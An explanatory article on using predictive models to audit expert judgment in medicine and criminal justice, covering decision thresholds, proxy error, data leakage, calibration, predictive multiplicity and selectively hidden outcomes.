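# Using predictive models to audit expert judgment in high-stakes decisions

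## What it means to audit experts against a predictive model

An audit of expert judgment compares decisions experts have already made with a predictive model's output on the same cases and with what then happened. It suits decisions that depend on a forecast. A doctor deciding whether to order a heart test has to predict what it will find, and a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has to predict whether the person will come back to court. The method draws on psychological research that has compared clinicians with formulas since the 1920s, and on newer work by economists who use machine learning (programs that learn a rule from many past cases) to look for mistakes in hospitals and courts.

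Suppose a patient comes to an emergency department with mild squeezing in the chest and some nausea. The doctor attributes it to acid reflux and sends the patient home without testing for a blocked coronary artery. Later, a researcher runs a model using only what the hospital had on file when the patient arrived, and it places the patient in the highest-risk group. This situation is common. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) examined 246,265 emergency visits to a large, top-ranked American hospital and found that physicians had tested only 38.3% of patients in the group with the highest predicted risk.

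So far this shows only that the doctor and the model disagree. The doctor may have missed a heart attack. But the doctor also saw the patient, heard the complaint, and perhaps looked at an electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) that is missing from the researcher's data. The model may be wrong about patients of this kind. Or the doctor may have put the risk just as high and still decided against testing, because the patient was too frail for the treatment that would follow a positive test.

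One patient's outcome can't show whether a doctor was right to skip a test. If one in twenty similar patients has a blockage, nineteen of every twenty sent home will be fine, whether or not sending them home was wise. So an auditor groups similar patients and counts what happened to those who went home untested. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that, in the untested group with the highest predicted risk, 15.6% had a major cardiac event or died within thirty days of their visit. Widely used clinical rules call for considering a test at 2%. The group was only 0.15% of untested patients, and the study needed further checks to address the possibility that they were too frail to treat. Still, the 15.6% rate is evidence of error, which the model's prediction alone was not.

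### Prediction, costs and action

An audit has to separate three parts of the doctor's choice. The doctor predicts how likely a blockage is, weighs how bad each kind of mistake would be, and then tests or does not test. How bad the mistakes would be determines the decision threshold, which is the level of risk above which an action is worth taking.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer write this down formally, and their rule becomes simple if one pretends that the test is never wrong. Let *b* be the probability of a blockage, *c*<sub>T</sub> the cost of the test, *c*<sub>S</sub> the cost of treatment (usually a stent, a tube that holds the artery open), and *τ* the value of the health that treatment restores. The hospital pays *c*<sub>T</sub> every time it tests. With probability *b* it finds a blockage and gains *τ* − *c*<sub>S</sub>. Testing is worthwhile when

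*b* (*τ* − *c*<sub>S</sub>) > *c*<sub>T</sub>, that is, when *b* > *c*<sub>T</sub> / (*τ* − *c*<sub>S</sub>).

The right-hand side is the threshold. If, hypothetically, a test costs $3,000 and treating a blockage is worth $100,000 after subtracting the cost of treatment, doctors should test anyone whose risk exceeds 3%. The threshold doesn't depend on the individual patient's risk. Two doctors who both put a patient's risk at 4% can therefore make different decisions without either having predicted badly, if one worries more about the harm an invasive test can do.

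A real doctor can depart from the same rule in two ways. The doctor may act on a mistaken estimate of *b*, or may gain privately from testing, such as through a fee, which lowers the effective cost of the test and therefore the threshold. A fee can only lead to too much testing, while mistaken estimates can lead doctors to test some patients too much and others too little. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found both overtesting and undertesting in the same hospital, which is their main reason for blaming judgment more than payment.

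Private information is what the expert could observe but the recorded data do not contain, such as how the patient looked, what the patient said, or an X-ray on the screen. Held-out data are cases that the researcher keeps out of the model's training and uses only to check it. This check needs separate cases because a flexible model fits chance patterns in its training cases along with the real pattern, and so looks more accurate on those cases than it will on new ones, as Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) explain in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*. The hospital study split its data by patient, so all of one person's visits were in either the training data or the held-out data. Otherwise, a model could have learned about a patient from one visit and then been tested on another.

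### The faults an audit looks for

A blind spot is a recognizable group of cases for which experts repeatedly overestimate or underestimate the risk. For example, the emergency physicians whom Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied gave too much weight to chest pain, the textbook sign of a heart attack, and so over-tested patients who had it.

Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case, by different experts or by one expert at different times. In one example cited by Ludwig and Mullainathan, the economists Eren and Mocan found that Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly. The loss had no bearing on the cases. Researchers measure noise by giving several experts the same file, or by fitting a model to an expert's own past decisions and checking how far the expert departs from it.

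Overconfidence means stating more extreme probabilities, or greater certainty, than the record justifies. A forecaster who says "90%" on a hundred occasions should be right about ninety times. If the forecaster is right only seventy times, the stated probabilities are badly calibrated, meaning they don't match how often the events occur. This fault is harder to find than the others because an auditor can detect it only when experts put a number on their belief. Many never do so in ordinary work, so researchers sometimes have to ask. In 1977–78, judges in Essex County, New Jersey, recorded for a researcher how likely they thought each of 960 defendants was to reoffend. According to Ludwig and Mullainathan, the correlation between these estimates and what the defendants had done twenty years later was about 0.2. The estimates were inaccurate but not necessarily overconfident, since a judge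 who gave every defendant the same middling probability would have been uninformative without being overconfident.

### Why use a model, and why not believe it

The reference model is the model used in such a comparison. The researcher fixes it before the comparison begins, and other people can rerun it. These two properties are the main reasons it is useful for auditing. A panel of senior colleagues could also review the doctor's decisions, but the panel might decide differently on a Friday than on a Monday, and nobody could repeat its deliberations exactly. A fixed model returns the same output for the same input every time, and its output is not affected by fatigue, concern for reputation or loyalty to colleagues.

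However, a model can give repeatable results without being accurate. Ludwig and Mullainathan, who are generally optimistic about algorithms in the courts, report that some algorithms were no more accurate than the judges whose errors they were meant to correct. They blame careless construction, and in particular two gaps they expect in nearly every dataset. The data omit some of what the decision-maker knew, and the recorded outcome captures only some of what the decision-maker was trying to achieve.

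The hospital study illustrates how large the first gap can be. Its model used 16,405 facts about each patient. If its predictions were right, testing the high-risk patients whom doctors had left untested would have found 2,738 positive results, whereas all the tests actually done in the same held-out data found 266. Mullainathan and Obermeyer thought this implausible. When they added ECG tracings for the patients who had them, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of those patients, and for every one of the untested patients at highest predicted risk. The original model had overestimated risk in the group where it disagreed most with the doctors.

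An inaccurate model can still help audit doctors if researchers use it only to pick out groups of patients whom doctors may have misjudged, then use recorded outcomes to check whether they did. These outcomes are test results for patients whom doctors tested, and later heart trouble or death for those they did not. An inaccurate model will overlook mistakes, but a high rate of heart attacks in a group of untested patients is a problem however the researcher came to look at that group. I think this is the most important design choice in the method. It requires outcomes that reflect the missed condition and evidence that the patients could have benefited from treatment. The first requirement is hard to meet because the doctor's own decision often leaves the most direct outcome unmeasured (here, the result of the test that nobody ordered). Researchers call this problem missing outcomes or selective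 labels.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer tested whether the physicians' disagreement with their model was no more than the usual difference between any two ways of estimating risk. They fitted two models on separate samples of patients, and the two agreed with each other much more closely than the model agreed with the physicians.

### Where the idea comes from

Scoring experts against a formula is much older than machine learning. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 released prisoners by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. For each man, Burgess counted how many of 21 facts, such as his age, offense and previous record, pointed towards success on parole, without weighting them. Prison psychiatrists also made their own predictions. Grove and Meehl knew of no earlier comparison of this kind when they wrote *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and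 Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996).

In his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected the studies that followed. He called a prediction "clinical" if a person combined the facts in their head, and "statistical" if an equation or table did. One of the studies, by Sarbin, compared predictions of first-term grades for 162 Minnesota freshmen. A clerk put each student's high-school rank and aptitude score into an equation. Counselors had both numbers, further tests, an eight-page form and an interview. The two methods did about equally well for women, with correlations of 0.70 for the equation and 0.69 for the counselors. The equation did better for men, with a correlation of 0.45 against the counselors' 0.35. Meehl called the difference insignificant in 1954, but Grove and Meehl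 later counted it as a significant win for the equation among the men, which suggests that the result of such a comparison depends partly on who scores it.

Meehl counted 16 to 20 studies, depending on which ones are included, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinician or better. The passages reproduced in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* are more careful than the book's reputation. Nearly all the studies predicted success in training, return to crime, or recovery from psychosis. Researchers often reported little about who the clinicians were or how skilled they were. Some equations had an unfair advantage because their weights were fitted to the same people whose outcomes they then predicted. Only five of the studies scored the clinicians individually, so the clinician remained, in Meehl's phrase, "a shadowy figure".

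Later studies mostly supported him. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis (a pooled statistical analysis) of 136 studies on health and human behavior, found that formulas were on average about 10% more accurate than clinicians. Grove and Meehl had already published an early summary of the same data, in which 64 studies favored the formula, 64 were ties and 8 favored the clinician. Ties included any gap smaller than the one between hit rates of 50% and 60%, and other ways of analyzing the data lowered the formula's share of clear wins from 47% to as little as 33%. But clinicians always had at least the information that the formula had, and in most studies they had more. The 8 studies that favored the clinician had nothing obvious in common.

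When experts and formulas predicted equally well, Grove and Meehl counted the tie for the formula, arguing that it is cheaper. That makes sense for choosing between the two, but it is less helpful for finding out what is wrong with the experts' judgment, because two predictors with the same hit rate may be wrong about different people. In Burgess's parole data, the two psychiatrists whose figures Meehl reported were right in 85% and 80% of the cases where they predicted success, against 76% for the formula, a simple count. Where they predicted failure, they were right in 30% and 51% of cases, against 69% for the formula. The formula wins this comparison, but an auditor would start from the psychiatrists' lower accuracy in predicting failure, and ask which prisoners they wrongly expected to fail and what they had seen in them.

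Averages can also hide wasteful testing in a hospital. Mullainathan and Obermeyer calculated that heart testing cost an average of $89,714 for each year of life gained, which is good value by the usual American standards. But when they sorted the tests by predicted risk, they found that 62% cost more than $150,000 per year of life gained. Older research compared how well experts and models predict, whereas the purpose of an audit is to find where the expert goes wrong and why. An audit can therefore be worth doing even when the expert is the better predictor overall.

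### Audit, decision support and automation

The same model can play very different parts depending on when its output reaches the expert.

| | When the expert sees the output | What settles the case | What comes of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | After deciding, if at all | The expert's judgment | Evidence about where experts err |
| Decision support | Before deciding | The expert's judgment, with the output as one input | A decision that may be better or worse for the help |
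| Automation | Before, or never | The model's output, formally or in practice | A decision without the expert's judgment |

With decision support, the expert can override the model's recommendation. The last row includes the words "in practice" because decision support can easily become automation without anyone announcing it. An expert who accepts every recommendation, from haste or from automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong), has stopped deciding, even if the hospital's or court's rules call the arrangement decision support.

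One of the studies in Meehl's book already tested a formula both alone and as an aid to experts. Melton had fourteen counselors predict the grades of 543 freshmen and compared their predictions with those of a two-variable equation. Eleven of the fourteen were less accurate than the equation when they predicted without it. When counselors knew the equation's prediction before making their own, they tended to do slightly worse than the equation alone, a result of borderline significance. Yet the weakest counselors predicted as well as the best ones once they could see the equation's predictions. Comparing only the unaided forecasts with the equation would not have shown how counselors performed with its help.

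## Choosing the decision, the outcome and the reference model

Most mistakes that ruin an audit happen before the auditor looks at any expert. The preparation has seven steps, and care in a later step can't repair a mistake in an earlier one. For example, calibrating a model well doesn't make up for choosing the wrong outcome to predict.

### 1. Pick the decision

The decision should depend on a forecast, come up often, and leave a recorded outcome behind.

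Some decisions depend on a forecast only if an assumption holds. Many American health systems run programs that give extra nursing time and appointments to patients with complex illnesses, and they use predictive models to choose the patients. As Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues point out in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), the aim is to help those who would benefit most, so the choice depends on the program's effect on each patient. A forecast of need can guide that choice only if the patients with the greatest needs also benefit most. An auditor who relies on an assumption like this should write it down, since a doctor who leaves out a very sick patient may have judged, correctly, that more appointments wouldn't help.

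How common the outcome needs to be depends on whether the auditor wants to assess experts individually. In *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, Feng, Hong and colleagues (2023) studied Chinese doctors who assessed couples planning a pregnancy, and compared each doctor with a model that predicted abnormal births. They warn that error rates are imprecise for doctors with few cases. If the outcome occurs in 5% of cases, a doctor with 60 patients sees about three, and missing two of them instead of one lowers the detection rate from 67% to 33%.

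Pooling the doctors gives steadier numbers but can understate their skill relative to the model. Some of these doctors labeled almost every pregnancy risky and others almost none. Feng and colleagues show that the average performance of such doctors can be worse than the model's even when each of them predicts as well as the model. The data should therefore record who made each decision.

The outcome needs a record that doesn't depend on the expert's opinion. Missing outcomes need methods of their own.

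### 2. Choose the outcome and test it for proxy error

The recorded outcome is usually a stand-in, or proxy, for what the expert cares about. Courts record arrests rather than crimes. Hospitals record billing codes, which staff mostly assign after discharge to claim payment. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* warns that these codes can omit a condition, exaggerate it, or list one that the doctor was only considering.

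Proxy error is hardest to notice when the model predicts the proxy well. Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial model of a type that health systems apply to about 200 million Americans a year, by industry estimates. It used one year of insurance claims, without race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the next year. The hospital they studied automatically put patients who scored above the 97th percentile forward for its extra-care program, and prompted doctors to consider the program for patients above the 55th. The researchers had scores, later costs and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

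The model treated Black and White patients alike when judged by cost but not when judged by health. Black and White patients with the same score later had roughly the same costs, $5,147 against $4,995 at the median score and $35,541 against $34,059 in the top 5%. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anemia than White patients with the same scores.

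The explanation was that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because of barriers to care and how the health system treats them. An accurate forecast of cost would therefore understate how ill they were. A simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

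Changing the outcome removed much of the error. The researchers trained three new models in the same way, one on total cost, one on avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) and one on the number of chronic conditions that flared up. Each model predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, but Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk 3% under the total-cost model, 21.0% under the avoidable-cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model. The manufacturer then repeated the original analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a combination of health and cost instead cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

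The choice of outcome would also have changed the verdict on the doctors. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Picking those with the worst predicted health among patients with similar scores would have given 26.9%. An auditor who used predicted cost as the standard would have found little fault with these doctors, and might have given lower ratings to any who preferred sicker patients with smaller bills. An auditor who used predicted health would have found a probable blind spot, though administrative rules that the simulations left out also affected enrollment.

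Checking a model against its own proxy can't reveal this kind of fault, but checking it against a second proxy sometimes can. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) considers a second measure that depends on the true outcome and has no other link to group membership, as one might hope of a blood test. If this measure differs between groups of people with the same score, the true outcome differs too. But a noisy measure can look equal across groups even when the true outcome isn't, so an auditor can use a second proxy to reject a reference model but not, without further assumptions, to approve one. A small sample can be enough for this kind of check. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that 1,024 patients, 3% of the data, were enough to identify the least biased outcome in the health-cost case.

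The auditor should run the test separately for each decision the expert could make, because the decision can change the proxy. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) reanalyzes the health-cost data. Among patients without high medical need, cost wrongly indicated high need for 37% of those outside the program and 64% of those in it, where closer supervision adds to the cost whatever the patient's health.

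Proxy error also undermines the usual advice to give a model every available input. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) derive when an extra input does harm. Take cases that are alike on the other inputs. Let *V* be the variance that the extra input adds to the model's predictions among them, and *C* the covariance between the new predictions and the true outcome. If the model predicts the proxy as well as its inputs allow, then

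change in mean squared error on the true outcome = *V* − 2*C*.

If the proxy is the true outcome, *C* equals *V* and the error falls by *V*. Otherwise, *C* can be less than half of *V*, or even negative, in which case the error grows.

For example, if neighborhood itself has little effect on crime, adding it to the model improves the forecast of arrests but worsens the forecast of crime. If two people have the same arrest record but one lives where police patrol heavily, that person needed fewer offenses to build up the record, and so has probably offended less but is more likely to be arrested again. A test on 25,918 felony cases had to simulate the crimes, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how large it is. The health-cost data are better evidence, although the public version is synthetic. A cost model with 128 inputs on current health found more high-need patients, at every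 program size, than one with 150 inputs that also included past spending and demographics.

### 3. Use only what the expert could have known

Giving the model information that arrived after the decision is leakage. It makes experts look worse than they are, because the model has information about the outcome that they lacked.

Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*. Using 422,534 admissions to a Boston hospital, they predicted death in the hospital from billing diagnoses alone, which staff finalize after discharge. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.976. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient who has the event above a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The model outperformed published models that used far more information, and its strongest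 predictors included the codes for brain death and palliative care. Of 92 published studies that used this hospital's data to predict events within the same admission, 37 included diagnosis codes as predictors, despite explicit warnings in the documentation.

Other leaks are less obvious:

- Progress notes often mention plans for discharge before the discharge happens, so filtering by date doesn't remove the clue, as *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) points out.
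- An intensive-care model of mortality had the total length of stay among its inputs, which nobody knows until the patient leaves. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports the error and replaces all the earlier results.
- In *OncoTraj* (2026), a benchmark for predicting when lung cancers stop responding to a drug, two inputs drew on samples taken after the cutoff date. Removing them cut the AUC from 0.92 to chance. The outcome was also at fault, since nearly every patient's cancer eventually progressed and there was little to predict.

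To prevent leakage, the auditor first fixes the moment of prediction and then checks whether the expert could have seen each input by then. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time the record system stored an item, because other dates often show when something happened rather than when anyone could read about it. They also want clinicians and database staff to check the list of inputs, and publications to state the source and timing of each kind of input. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends reconstructing and freezing what was visible at the moment of prediction.

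Some inputs arrive in time but come from the expert's own judgment. When a doctor starts antibiotics for suspected sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the record of that treatment reveals the diagnosis, as *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* notes. A model that uses this record partly repeats the doctor's opinion, so it's a poor independent check. The auditor can fit the model with and without inputs that record the expert's actions, and use the version without them as the reference.

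### 4. Train on outcomes, not on past decisions

Researchers can train a model on outcomes or on experts' past decisions, but only a model trained on outcomes can show that experts misjudge risk. A model trained on doctors' past testing decisions will reproduce their omissions, so its agreement with the doctors is not evidence that they were right.

Decision-trained models also show which facts influence experts' decisions. An expert's departures from such a model help to measure noise, though some will reflect information the model lacks. When both kinds of model are fitted to the same cases, and the outcome model predicts high risk where the decision model predicts that doctors won't test, doctors may have a habitual blind spot.

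### 5. Split the data by person and by decision-maker

The split should keep all of one person's cases together, as in the heart-testing study. Ramadan and colleagues also split by date, training on the first 70% of admissions, tuning on the next 10% and testing on the last 20%. They removed anyone who appeared in the training set from the tuning and test sets. With a random split, the model could have learned from cases later than those it was tested on. *bioLeak* (2026) adds that near-duplicate records make test cases artificially easy even when the duplicates don't contain the answer.

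Splitting the data by decision-maker guards against a model that learns how particular doctors write their records. In the billing-code study, one of the more useful codes was a superficial injury to the cornea. The researchers suspect it marked patients stable enough for staff to document minor complaints. Habits like this differ between doctors, so the model may be less accurate for a doctor whose cases were not in the training data, and holding out some doctors entirely shows by how much.

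An auditor who singles out experts also needs a separate sample to measure the model's advantage over them. The doctors who look worst in one set of cases are partly unlucky, so using the same cases would exaggerate the advantage. Feng and colleagues used one part of their data to identify the doctors whom the model outperformed (46.1% of all doctors, 53.3% in rural clinics and 37.1% in urban ones) and another part to estimate the effect of replacing them. If there are only a few experts, there may be too few cases to do this, and a split by date is then the best option.

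### 6. Check calibration overall and by group

An auditor compares the model's probabilities with a decision threshold, so the probabilities have to be well calibrated. A high AUC doesn't ensure this, because halving every probability would leave the ranking, and so the AUC, unchanged.

A model can be well calibrated overall but overestimate risk in one group and underestimate it in another. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of heart attack for each of 1,000 patients, half of whom have diabetes. If 75 patients with diabetes and 25 without it have heart attacks, the total matches the prediction, but the true rates are 15% and 5%. An auditor using the model with a testing threshold of 8% would wrongly fault doctors for not testing the patients without diabetes.

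The check should therefore cover every group the audit will report on, particularly near the threshold, and should use the best available outcome as well as the proxy. Cases where the model and the experts disagree most need a separate check, because the heart-testing model overestimated risk in such cases.

### 7. Freeze the model and write the plan

Once the model passes these checks, the auditor stops changing it and archives everything others would need to rerun it, including the fitted model, the code, the software versions, the random seeds and the data extraction query. Privacy rules often keep the records themselves out of the archive. Obermeyer and colleagues dealt with this by publishing their code with a synthetic dataset.

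The auditor next writes the analysis plan, before anyone links the experts' decisions to the model's outputs. The plan names the threshold, the groups, the smallest group worth reporting, and the results that would count as expert error. If an auditor tests twenty unrelated groups in which the experts make no mistakes, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one apparent blind spot is 64%. If someone later finds a fault in the model, the auditor should issue a new version and list each change, as the intensive-care researchers did.

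### Why equally accurate models disagree about one person

Freezing a model makes its output repeatable, but another equally accurate model might have given a different output for the same person, because models can make different mistakes and still have the same accuracy. If two models each make wrong yes-or-no forecasts for 100 of 1,000 patients, and both are wrong about only 20 of the same patients, they disagree about 160 patients.

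Models trained on the same data can perform about equally well overall but give different predictions for individual cases, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Flexible models start from random settings and process the training cases in random order. Many also have more adjustable parameters than training cases, so they can fit the data about equally well in many ways. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found predictive multiplicity throughout medical AI, with small changes in training altering individual patients' predictions while overall performance stayed statistically indistinguishable.

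An auditor can measure the disagreement by refitting the model many times. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, refitted each model 100 times and calculated two numbers for every patient. The first is the width of the range that contains the middle 95% of the patient's predicted risks. The second is the flip rate, which is the share of pairs of refitted models that put the patient on opposite sides of the decision threshold. If *k* of *B* models put the patient above it,

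flip rate = 2*k*(*B* − *k*) / [*B*(*B* − 1)].

With 70 of 100 models above the threshold, the flip rate is 42%. An even split gives the maximum, about 50%.

In simulated data with 5,000 training cases, logistic regression (a simple weighted formula) and neural networks had accuracies of 74.0% to 74.1%, but the networks' predictions for individuals were much less stable. Changing only a network's random seed could change its predictions about as much as drawing a new training sample did. The same pattern appeared in records of deaths after heart attacks. When a simple model is as accurate as a complex one, its more stable predictions are a good reason to choose it as the reference.

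Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) combine two kinds of stability in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*. They average the probabilities from several refitted models (an ensemble) and take the distance between that average and the cutoff, which is the ensemble margin. Then they alter the case's inputs slightly at random and subtract the average amount by which the models' predictions move:

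consistency = |average prediction − ½| − average change under small alterations.

A low score means that another set of refits might well have put the case on the other side of the cutoff. Banerjee and colleagues use the score to check models rather than experts, and send low-scoring cases to a human reviewer. In one experiment they trained 100 versions of the early language model BERT to judge whether two sentences meant the same, varying only the random seed. About 40% of the wrong predictions went unreviewed with one version, 25% with three and about 15% with all 100. Ten versions did almost as well as all 100.

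An auditor of experts would measure how far each prediction is from the decision threshold, which in heart testing is closer to 2% than 50%. The 15% that still escaped shows that models can agree and all be wrong. This will happen when refits share a bad proxy or data leakage.

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found that similarly accurate models of reoffending agreed about individuals much more than in the theoretical worst case. Where the models differed, using the lowest risk estimate for each inmate worked well. An auditor can apply the same caution by counting a risk as overlooked only when every refit puts the case above the threshold.

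Even so, a single case is weak evidence. If a patient's flip rate is 42%, the reference model put the patient above the threshold partly because of the random seed, so that result can't support a claim that the doctor erred. Claims about groups are more reliable because patients' outcomes don't depend on the seed. The seed does affect which patients fall into the high-risk group, though, so the auditor should redraw the group with each refit and report how much its event rate varies.

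### Language models as reference models

A large language model can estimate a probability from a written case file without being trained on the auditor's own data, which makes it attractive when the evidence is mostly prose. But it is harder to keep unchanged than an ordinary statistical model.

**Variation between runs.** Language models usually choose words partly at random, so the same file can produce 10% on one run and 25% on the next. Rewording the question can also shift the answer. The auditor should fix the wording and settings, run every case many times, use the median as the reference and report the spread. Switching off the randomness doesn't solve the problem, because the result still depends on the wording. Further training on the auditor's own cases doesn't solve it either. The language models in Banerjee and colleagues' experiments were trained this way and still disagreed.

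**Withdrawn versions.** A company that hosts a model can change or retire it, and then nobody can rerun the audit. The safest choice is a model whose weights (the numbers that define it) the auditor can download and archive. If only a hosted model is good enough, the auditor should record the exact version and dates, keep every prompt and output, and repeat the main analysis with an archived model. Others can use the stored outputs to check the calculations, but they can't generate new outputs from a retired model.

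**Outcomes already seen in training.** The model's training text may contain the answer, such as a news report of a defendant's later arrest or the result of an election forecasters were trying to predict. This is another form of leakage, and it is harder to trace because companies rarely publish their training data. Telling the model to ignore later events does not prevent it. The auditor should use cases whose outcomes occurred after the model's training data end, and block web searches. If older cases are unavoidable, the auditor can compare accuracy on cases with outcomes before and after that date. A sharp drop suggests that the model was recalling outcomes.

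**A model's preference for its own output.** Language models used as judges tend to favor their own output. Asking a language model whether its own assessment or the doctor's is better therefore biases the comparison against the doctor. Scoring both against recorded outcomes avoids this. If the reasoning itself needs to be judged, the judges should be people who don't know which assessment came from the model.

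## Handling outcomes that the experts' own decisions hid

Even with a well-built reference model, an auditor may be unable to evaluate many decisions because nobody knows what would have happened if the expert had decided differently. In bail cases, for example, courts record whether released defendants return, but jailed defendants have no chance to miss court. The outcomes are therefore missing for exactly the people whose detention the auditor wants to assess.

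The judge's decision isn't always the only reason a defendant stays in jail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that judges often set an amount of bail, and some defendants stay in jail because they can't afford it. Decisions hide outcomes wherever an organization screens people in or out. A bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. If doctors end life support for a comatose patient because they expect no recovery, nobody can find out whether they were right.

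### Why the visible cases mislead

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, pointed out that released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants, because judges chose whom to release. A model can therefore appear very accurate when tested on released defendants but be badly wrong about the rest.

Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical files. In court, the judge sees that half have brought relatives who promise to get them to their hearings. The judge releases those 500, of whom 50 miss court, and jails the other 500, of whom 250 would have missed court. A model trained on the released defendants predicts a 10% risk for this kind of file. It appears perfectly calibrated when tested on other released defendants, but the true rate for all defendants with this file is 30%.

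Suppose a judge jails 500 defendants, 250 of whom would have missed court if released. An auditor who fills in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions might count only 50 and conclude that the judge jailed most of the 500 needlessly. That conclusion depends on assuming that people with the same file carry the same risk whether or not the judge jailed them. The assumption would be true, and the criticism fair, if the judge had decided by tossing a coin. The released defendants' records could look the same whether or not the assumption is true, so the auditor can't use them to test it.

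Researchers using medical data sometimes make the mistake of counting every untested patient as healthy, which assumes that doctors never fail to test a sick person.

An audit can check directly whether experts were too lenient, but it needs some further assumption to show that they were too strict. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a small-loans company. When a loan officer approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right. When the officer refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record.

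### Reweighting the visible cases

The standard statistical correction gives more weight to cases with known outcomes when the experts' decisions usually hide the outcomes of similar cases. If judges released one in five defendants with a certain record, each released defendant with that record counts five times.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact answers by relying on the same two assumptions as this kind of correction. The first is that, among cases with the same recorded facts, the expert's decision is unrelated to the outcome. The judge who looked for relatives in the courtroom violates this assumption. The second, called overlap or positivity, is that every kind of case has a real chance of having its outcome observed. In New Hampshire, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, and if none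 are released, weighting cannot estimate what they would have done.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), which gives the New Hampshire example, argues that overlap is unreasonable to assume whenever the people hiding the outcome are also trying to predict it. If experts are all confident in a decision that hides the outcome, they will all make it, and the data will contain no outcomes for that kind of case. Reweighting is still a reasonable baseline for an audit, but it can't rule out that the experts disagreed with the model because they had private information.

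### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

A better approach uses the fact that some experts are stricter than others. One doctor may send home a patient whom another would admit. If the two doctors see similar patients, the more lenient doctor's records include outcomes that the stricter doctor's decisions hide. Lakkaraju and colleagues developed this into a method called contraction. The auditor starts with the most lenient expert's cases, uses the model to make that expert's decisions stricter, and compares the resulting outcomes with those of an expert who was that strict.

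Say a lenient doctor sees 1,000 patients, admits 100 and discharges 900, 54 of whom have a serious event after going home. The model ranks the 900 by risk, and the auditor supposes the hospital had also admitted the riskiest 100, who account for 25 of the events. That leaves 800 discharged patients and 29 events. A strict doctor with 1,000 similar patients also discharges 800, and 40 of them have an event.

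| | Admitted | Discharged | Events after discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient doctor | 100 | 900 | 54 |
| Strict doctor | 200 | 800 | 40 |
| Lenient doctor, then the model | 200 | 800 | 29 |

At the same discharge rate, the model's ranking gives 11 (27.5%) fewer events. The auditor didn't have to guess any outcomes, because the lenient doctor had sent home every patient the model moved.

The table also shows how many unnecessary admissions came from the strict doctor's caution. Because the two groups of patients are similar, about the same number in each would have had an event if everyone had gone home. That number is unknown, but it cancels out when the auditor subtracts one doctor's results from the other's. The strict doctor admitted 100 more patients and had 14 fewer events, so 86 of the extra admissions were, on balance, unnecessary. The model's 100 extra admissions covered 25 events,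 so 75 were unnecessary.

Several things have to be true before this counts against the strict doctor.

**The doctors must see similar patients.** If the strict doctor works nights and sees sicker people, 40 events may be a good result. Random or near-random assignment, such as a rota set without regard to who is in the waiting room, makes it plausible that the patients are similar. The auditor should check this by comparing the two groups' ages, complaints and medical histories.

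**The doctors must affect outcomes only through the decision.** If a lenient doctor also gives unusually careful advice at discharge, that doctor's patients will have fewer events for reasons unrelated to whom the doctor sends home.

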